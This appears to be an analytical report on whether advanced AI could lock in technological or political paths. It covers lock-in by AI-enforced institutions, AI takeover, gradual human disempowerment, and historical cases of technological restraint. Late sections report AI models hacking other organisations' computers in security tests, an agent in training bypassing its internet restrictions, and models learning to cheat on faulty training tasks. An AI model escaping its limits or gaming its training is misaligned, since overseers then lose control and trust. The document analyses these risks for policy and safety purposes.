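The four-month figure is only an average, and some evidence suggests a longer lag. The unofficial analysis *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest, which would make it seven or eight months. Its private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, if the services hosting the open models ran them badly. For hacking and other cyber skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to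 seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for cyber skills is six to seven months.

Those months give people who defend computer systems a head start with the best closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare. In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could already attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security repairs before users receive them, and the model turned such repairs into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. No American company could have prevented these attacks by withdrawing its own models.

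If every closed laboratory stopped releasing models, open developers would probably catch up within a year and then take the lead. They might also slow down, because some of them train on closed models' answers. Nobody knows how much of their progress depends on this, so the gap between open and closed models is a poor guide to how fast open models would improve without closed ones to follow.

### Whether people could uninvent AI

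The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that, contrary to a common view, nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented even though humanity can't forget the physics. Their reason was that building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Weapons designers told them that calculations alone could not show whether a new design would work, and that newcomers needed years beside experienced colleagues to develop the necessary judgement. If all design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, a country that later wanted a bomb would partly have to invent it again.

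Some historical evidence supports them. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets didn't test a copy until August 1949. A shortage of uranium also held them up, so missing skill explains only part of the delay. Fogbank, a secret material used in American warheads, is a clearer case. When officials needed more of it in the 2000s, the factory hadn't made it since the 1980s, few records survived and most of the staff had left. Engineers took years to make it properly again, and eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first workers hadn't recognised.

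MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed that people could uninvent nuclear weapons only partly, since a country starting again would at least know that a bomb was possible. Their argument applies to one part of AI, the training of the largest models. Engineers learn from experience how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together and when to abandon a training run that is going wrong. Companies publish little of this knowledge, and some of it would disappear if nobody trained a large model for twenty years.

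But this skill has not kept others out for long. With a spy's help, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, whereas open developers take months to match the best closed models. Researchers have published the basic methods, and engineers who change jobs take much of the rest with them.

Unlike a bomb, a model also stores skill. Someone who has never trained a model can download one, use it, and ask it to explain how training works or to write the code. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested could already devise and run small training experiments. If every AI engineer retired tomorrow, the saved models could help their successors learn the work, though probably not everything about running a huge data centre.

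People would be more likely to lose the ability to make the chips. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* points out that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that etch the finest circuits, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC leads in producing chips with such circuits. Chipmaking relies heavily on skills that are hard to put into writing. When TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it postponed the opening because it couldn't find enough specialised workers there, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

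If the companies behind today's AI chips closed and their staff scattered, the chips would wear out and nobody could replace them for years. People could still run small models on ordinary computers, but they would struggle to train more powerful ones. The closures would also do enormous damage outside AI, because the same factories make chips for phones, cars and hospitals. A government that wanted to stop larger training runs would do better to restrict who can buy the chips than to destroy the ability to make them.

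### The layers compared

An asterisk marks an estimate. The other entries come from the cases above.

| Layer | Who can undo it | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company that runs it | Less than a day to remove; GPT-4o's final retirement came six months after its first removal | Complaints and some lost customers* |
| Software and workflows | Each business that uses the model | Weeks or months to change models*; 11 days to convert Bun to another language | About $165,000 for Bun*; much more to work without AI* |
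| Laws and public services | Legislatures, agencies and courts | Four days for A-level grades; more than four years for Robodebt | A$721 million in promised refunds for Robodebt, plus compensation |
| Published weights | Everyone with a copy, acting together | Probably never* | No realistic payment would recover every copy* |
| Knowledge of how to train large models | Every country and company able to train one, acting together | Twenty years or more without practice* | The benefits of more advanced AI, and of other advanced chips if the factories close* |

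## Judging whether advanced AI could make a path permanent

For a technological path to become permanent, something would have to keep defending it against everyone who later wanted to leave it. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, for example, but people can still build something different. Rulers have often tried to defend their choices in this lasting way, and AGI might give them means that earlier rulers lacked.

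### Why past regimes did not last

Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list outside intervention among the main reasons states have not lasted. Outsiders can also weaken a state merely by setting an example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

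Death has also limited what rulers can preserve. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor had denounced him. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both the Soviet Union and communist China. New technology changes values too. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

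Regimes also fall to rebels, often because the people who should protect the regime stand aside or change sides. In March 1917 soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days.

AGI could weaken all these causes of change. Software doesn't age, and an automated army has no soldiers who might change sides. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and technological upheaval would end once there was little left to invent. So the failures of past regimes are weak evidence that a future one must fail, though that doesn't mean it would succeed.

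### How an institution could last

Suppose a world government wants to enforce a constitution forever, and has AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The government would first have to preserve what the constitution means. Writing does this badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. But an AI system could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the constitution's drafters, and the government could store that system and consult it whenever a new case arose.

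Digital storage can be extremely reliable. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in any year, independently of the others, and the government compares the copies every year and corrects any that disagree with the majority. With nine copies, the chance of losing the bit's correct value within a million years is about 1%. With 31 copies, the chance of losing even one of a trillion bits in that time is about three in a million. The government would have to keep the copies far apart, because an earthquake could destroy every copy in one building.

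The government would then need to enforce the constitution without relying on people who might refuse. AI systems could serve as its soldiers, police and officials, and could watch everyone else. In 2022, chips that could do roughly as many calculations as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. If an AI guard needed that much computing, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, about six times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, this would cost $7 trillion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer, and they doubt that a government would need to watch everyone so closely.

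The hardest part is keeping the AI systems loyal, because they must keep learning about the world and what they learn might change their goals. The government could regularly have a fresh copy of the original system check the later ones. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's restatement of this argument for Forethought, compares such checks to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. For important decisions, the government could give the facts to many fresh copies in different orders and take a majority vote.

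Voting among the copies removes random errors, but it would not help if one argument persuaded every copy to abandon the constitution. Finnveden and his co-authors answer that a cautious government could keep its AI systems away from such arguments, or stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. A permanent institution may therefore be most secure if it stagnates.

New generations of AI pose a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country could guarantee that its AI will never help it to trample on others, and points out that each system would have to build the same guarantee into its successor. If each generation had a 99% chance of doing this correctly, the guarantee would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. Checks by the original system should stop errors from accumulating, but an old system might not understand a much more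 capable new one. The country could improve its AI in small steps, with several weaker systems checking each stronger one, or stop improving it.

The whole argument needs these conditions:

- AGI exists, and somebody has spent the time and money to make it suitable for a stable institution.
- Its makers have solved alignment well enough. They need to align only human-level systems, and small differences between the AI's values and their own may not matter.
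- The institution can detect and correct drift in its AI systems' goals.
- It starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It uses this to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling beyond its reach.
- It keeps copies of everything it needs in many places, with energy supplies that would survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.
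- Its goals include staying in power.

Finnveden and his co-authors allow some exceptions. An alien civilisation might be stronger, usable resources will eventually run out, and some event might disrupt the whole universe. They are also unsure whether hackers could cause worldwide damage in such a centralised world. They consider the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but are less certain of those about alignment and drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a stagnant society could achieve it. Leaving aside the danger of aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

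These are claims about what is possible, and the paper doesn't argue that anyone is likely to do it. It also assumes that the alignment problem would be easier for a dominant institution, which could use slow and expensive methods without fear of competitors. In a race, though, a country or company would probably have to build powerful AI before it became dominant, while rivals were still pressing it to hurry.

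### What else could make values last

MacAskill lists several other ways people could make their values last. One is immortality, through medicine or through copying a mind into a computer. Immortality alone might change little. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. But it matters much more if AI also protects the ruler from rebellion. Suppose a ruler has an 8% chance of overthrow and a 2% chance of death each year. That ruler holds power for ten years on average, or 12.5 years if immortal. If AI police cut the yearly risk of overthrow to 0.1%, the average rises to about 48 years for a mortal ruler and 1,000 years for an immortal one.

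MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might not work as well as it sounds, because copies of a selfish person would each care only about themselves and could fight one another.

Rulers could also design the people or AI systems that come after them. A government could keep control without secret police if its population were designed to love it. Even without a dictator, each generation might remove its successors' capacity to disagree. That could block moral progress, which may depend on new generations replacing old ones. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances this way, as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. People might also learn to edit their own minds, which would let a religious zealot choose never to doubt again.

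MacAskill thinks outside disruption could also decline. If power became concentrated in one government, no competitor would push it to change. A dictator might still decide to give up power, but wouldn't have to listen to anyone who argued for it. If several powers survived, a lasting advantage for defenders could preserve the balance between them. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill suggests a star system might be so easy to defend that whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely.

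A group could make its control permanent in stages. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the point at which a group can use each period of power to secure a longer one, as in his example of leaders who secure ten years, then twenty, then forty. Whether the group stays in power indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the group has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the group has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

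MacAskill thinks people can probably already reach this point, and that the American founders may even have done so. Their liberal values have survived for about 250 years in modified form, and might last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AI-enforced institutions. But if that happens, much of the credit will belong to people making decisions now.

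He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Suppose the long-run future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. The variance falls by a third if events this century move the odds to about 79 to 21 in favor of either outcome. The expected fall is also a third if this century has a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise leaves the odds unchanged. So the estimate could mean that partial lock-in is likely, or that total lock-in is possible but less likely than not.

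The estimate is MacAskill's judgement. He doesn't derive it from data or a formal model, and nobody knows how to measure the value of the long-run future. He also says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen.

### Losing control to AI

A path could also become permanent without anyone planning it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that AI systems could end up ruling the world if developers keep building more capable ones without solving alignment. Failing to solve alignment therefore removes one route to lock-in but creates another, unless people stop building such systems.

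An AI that had taken power could copy itself, correct its errors and watch for opponents, just as a government could. It would also have an alignment problem, because its successors might not share its goals, so its rule might be less stable than that of a government that had solved alignment. But a change in the AI's goals would be unlikely to give control back to people.

### Losing influence gradually

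People might also lose influence without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on human work and cooperation. Payments to labour have stayed near 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

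Governments would need people less too. Suppose workers pay $70 of every $100 a government collects. A general strike that halves what they pay would cost the government $35. If AI companies paid $90 and workers paid $10, the same strike would cost it only $5. A government with AI soldiers also wouldn't have to worry that human soldiers might refuse its orders.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing the money, could make people dependent on the state just as they lose influence over it. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. People might live comfortably but have little say or, in a worse version, be unable to afford enough land and energy to live.

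Culture could become harder to change in a similar way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions influence people, people influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In this loop, values can settle on a consensus that is worse for most or all groups. In an extension of the model, values chosen by an AI developer keep pulling different subcultures together, even when people have little influence on one another. The model doesn't measure whether this is happening in the real world.

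Rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource, may be the closest real example of states that don't need their people's work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that such states have little incentive to look after their citizens, and that most of those citizens live in abject poverty. This describes two of its examples, Saudi Arabia and Oman, poorly, because their governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. Both countries better fit the milder version of gradual disempowerment.

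The wider evidence is mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. That supports the proposal in *Token Taxes* to pass a tax on AI use while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens.

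*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI alone doesn't meet this standard, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. A society could rely on AI for almost everything and still be able to vote for something else, but its people might discover too late that their votes no longer had any effect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of human control until they had given up authority. It also says that researchers still need a clear formal definition of gradual disempowerment.

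Studies of individual chatbot users can't settle whether advanced AI could make a path permanent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes a person whose view of reality an AI has distorted from a population that has lost its place in the economy and the state. The person can recover by seeking better advice, but the population may need power it no longer has to recover.

### Whether the effects would really last

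A common objection to all these arguments is that the effects of present choices will fade over time. Empires and religions have risen and fallen, so whatever people do now may make no predictable difference in a million years. People who hold this view often make an exception for human extinction, which would be permanent.

MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. History could be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He also questions whether extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing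 extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation lives here, and that matters only if some civilisations are predictably better than others.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks only extinction has predictable long-term effects. But a more thorough sceptic could accept it and conclude that preventing extinction also matters less for the distant future than people suppose.

Finnveden and his co-authors add that even a small chance of entering a stable state builds up over time. If the world has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and more than 99% within 5,000. But if it could leave, with a 0.1% chance each year, it would spend only half its time in that state.

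Another critic, the economist Robin Hanson, argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable for so long. He is probably right about people, who change their minds as they live, but his objection has less force for AI systems, because an institution could restore one to an earlier state whenever its values began to drift. Hanson also warns that lock-in could come from a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, even if the aim were to give humanity time to reflect on its values.

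Rival powers are a more serious problem for the argument because it rests on the assumption that one institution is dominant. Outsiders helped undermine many past regimes, and no AI laboratory has yet kept a lead for long. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, but that depends on AI progress becoming self-sustaining. He also suggests that rivals could build AI to enforce permanent treaties between them. Each would need to verify what the other's AI was designed to do, and the United States and China have no agreed way to do that.

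A different objection to the gradual scenarios is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička, points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers may be highly skilled professionals who are better able to organise. The European Union, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at the same speed or in the same way.

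Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists, so predicting human disempowerment might prevent it. He also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it or they have become attached to it, and these groups could come into conflict.

His criticism makes a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness less plausible, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The strike worked because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when employers no longer need workers and AI helps police stop protests before they grow. Jedlička accepts that a government that suppressed a revolt could strengthen the existing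 order and perhaps decide a society's path permanently. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while people can still withhold work that others need.

### Where haste would matter most

Many mistakes in building a permanent institution could be corrected. A government that stored its constitution badly could store it again, and a country that taxed AI too lightly could raise the tax while voters still had power. Haste would be most dangerous in giving AI systems control of armies, police and surveillance before establishing that the systems are reliable and whose orders they will refuse.

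That step matters in all the routes to lock-in. A would-be dictator needs a loyal force, and a misaligned AI could take over more easily if it already controlled one. Gradual disempowerment also becomes much harder to reverse once soldiers and police can no longer refuse orders, because until then a bad government still depends on people who might stop cooperating.

Self-interest would do the most harm when people decide whom the AI obeys. A leader could demand its personal loyalty, and others could accept this as a temporary measure because they fear a rival. Someone must also decide which orders a military AI will refuse, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the government alone decides, there is one less check on its abuse of power.

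Even well-meaning people could do lasting harm by fixing an AI's goals too early. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives the example of AI systems built in 2026 that take too little account of whether digital minds can suffer. Even if people recognised the mistake by 2050, the systems might by then be too entrenched to change. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, many researchers think people must be able to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, but a permanent guarantee would probably require removing that ability.

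Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest it could be good to build an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution could protect democracy from a coup while leaving later generations free to change their laws. But it might need the same loyal AI police as a dictatorship, so its founders would have to be willing to let voters overrule them.

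## Checking the claim against technologies that were stopped or slowed

AGI might one day let a government or company defend its path of AI development against everyone who wanted to leave it. Nobody can do that yet, so earlier attempts to stop or slow a technology are still some guide to how hard it would be to redirect AI. Several succeeded, but we can't infer from them how often such attempts succeed.

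### Why famous cases don't give a rate

Suppose campaigners tried to stop 100 profitable technologies and succeeded with 20. Historians notice 90% of the failures, because people still use those technologies, but only 25% of the successes, because technologies that were never built leave little evidence. They would count 72 failures and 5 successes, and estimate the success rate at about 6% instead of the true 20%. If they also found 30 technologies that companies had dropped for lack of profit, and mistakenly counted them as successes, their estimate would rise to 33%.

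Both errors are hard to avoid. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more analysis. He argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate restraint because they remember the failures of arms control and forget the weapons nobody built. Few people have heard, for example, that the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

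Maas's examples also show the opposite problem. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. He says electric cars lost popularity in the United States after 1900 because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further without stopping. Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of risk and cost, and it's hard to say which mattered more. Maas accepts that motives are difficult to separate. He adds in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* that he doesn't yet think restraint is warranted for AI.

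Nuclear weapons come closest to giving a rate at which governments abandon a technology. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that governments started or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so 22 to 29 of the programmes, or 71% to 76%, ended without a lasting arsenal. But several of those governments gave up under American pressure or could rely on American protection. The rate also covers only how many countries gave up the weapon, which still exists. If one careless AI developer could harm everyone, persuading three-quarters of developers to stop wouldn't be enough.

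The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a stricter test. A case qualifies only if somebody expected to gain a great deal from a technology and held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. This excludes a company that drops an unprofitable product, or a profitable one for fear of lawsuits.

AI Impacts has investigated only three such cases, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, with benefits of perhaps $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have made American nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test the first Covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available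 more than a month sooner, but ethical objections kept researchers from doing it.

Even these cases may not pass the test. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest doubt is who could have collected the gains. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people, but few of them would pay the company that sprayed the particles. AI companies charge their customers directly. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or a cooler planet, but isn't sure how AI compares with drug development. AI companies are therefore probably more tempted than the people in at least two of the three cases.

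The nuclear case also suggests that restraint can reinforce itself. Until about 1970, reactors became cheaper as engineers gained experience. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less and costs stopped falling. This is the process in Arthur's model, since each unbuilt plant made the next one less attractive. A taboo may be a weaker restraint. Research on cooling the planet was taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

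### Five cases compared

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once standard in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought regulation for years. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production. They later agreed to end it, and every country has now joined. DuPont, the largest producer, could sell the substitutes, so it didn't have to leave the business. Scientists can detect cheating from air samples. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012. Others traced at least 40% of the rise to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

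South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs. F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme soon after he became president in 1989, and told parliament about it in 1993, after the bombs were gone. When he gave the order, Cuba had already agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Critics suspect that the white government also didn't want a black government to inherit the bombs. Whatever the motive, de Klerk gave up something that had lost most of its value to him, and he needed no other country's consent. International inspectors could check the uranium against the factory's records. South Africa kept that uranium, so it could rebuild a bomb faster than a country starting from nothing.

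In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous bacteria. The pause lasted about seven months, and it held partly because the biologists expected to resume their experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with rules, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. American officials turned these into formal guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the danger came to seem smaller. A San Francisco laboratory nevertheless used genetic material in 1977 before officials had approved it, and the public found out only later, from a journalist.

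Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though a few of the 75 allowed exceptions. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, so there is little demand for editing. But an edited child looks like any other, so a clinic that kept quiet could escape notice for years.

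The worst failure was in stopping biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but provides for no routine inspections, took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union had helped negotiate the treaty but was secretly expanding its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

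| Case | Who gained from going on | Substitute | Could others see cheating? | Who had to agree | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Manufacturers and their customers | Yes, often from the same firms | Yes, in air samples | Nearly every country | Yes, with one large breach |
| South Africa's bombs | A government losing its reasons to want them | Better relations abroad | Yes, once inspectors had the records | One government | Yes, since about 1990 |
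| Recombinant DNA | Researchers, later drug companies | Safer methods for the same work | Partly | A small scientific community | Seven months, then rules that loosened |
| Heritable gene editing | A few clinics and parents | Embryo screening for most couples | Hardly | Every country with a capable clinic | Mostly, but one scientist broke it |
| Biological weapons | Armies wanting a secret weapon | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Hardly | Nearly every country | In many countries, but not in the Soviet Union |

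Having fewer parties doesn't explain the successes, because almost every country had to agree to restrict CFCs. A good substitute and a way to detect cheating seem more important. But five cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, and because these five are famous, they may not be representative, which is also the problem with using them to estimate rates.

AI looks harder to stop than most technologies that have been stopped or slowed. The companies that would have to stop developing it are the ones earning revenue from it. Narrow tools could replace general agents for some jobs but not others. Satellites can find a large data centre, but AI Impacts points out that outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine. Few companies can train the most capable models today, though open developers are only months behind. AI Impacts also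 notes that two nuclear power plants pose roughly twice the risk of one, so stopping some plants still reduces the risk, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten everyone.

Maas adds that developers have found it easier to give up a technology that needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way. Giving it up was also easier if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. He finds these conditions weak or missing in AI, where laboratories sell each model while they build the next.

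### What the laboratories paused in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Their response is the most direct evidence so far of whether leading AI companies can stop.

OpenAI described its pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the incident, it stopped its best models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then let jobs resume one by one as they met stricter rules. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) on the latest models it planned to release. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

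A separate worry was Astra, a coming model that looked capable of attacking well-protected systems by itself. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would delay parts of Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause that February. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability and said the company would release it soon, though some smaller experiments were still on hold.

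In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also stopped using riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed, but some tasks still needed a manual review. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes this pause as smaller than OpenAI's.

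Anthropic had interrupted more of its work in the spring. In April, after finding that models were learning to cheat from faulty practice tasks, it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These interruptions came three months before it disclosed the break-ins, so public embarrassment over them can't have been the reason.

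OpenAI's safeguards failed again on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, when an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and it is unclear how much of this work had restarted by early December.

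OpenAI also gave up a planned release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date. A company gives up more by shelving a finished product than by postponing an experiment, so this is better evidence of restraint than the August pause. But OpenAI still has the model and can repair it or build on it.

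### A letter and an essay

Staff at the laboratories had already asked for something broader. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that a day later the letter had 1,224 signatures and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

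The letter's signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories accept that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI helped with the wording. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described the same collective action problem eight months earlier and suggested that the laboratories themselves might create pressure for safe development if they worked together.

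On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His reasons were that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that the summer's incidents had shown what uncontrolled agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as believing that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

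He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips from China so that a slowdown doesn't let it take the lead.

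Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman agreed that AI needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not slow the race inside the laboratories, where the summer's incidents began.

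Governments were less willing to accept a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and listing what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. The companies had therefore made the most progress on the step they could take without anyone's permission.

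### A change of path or a delay

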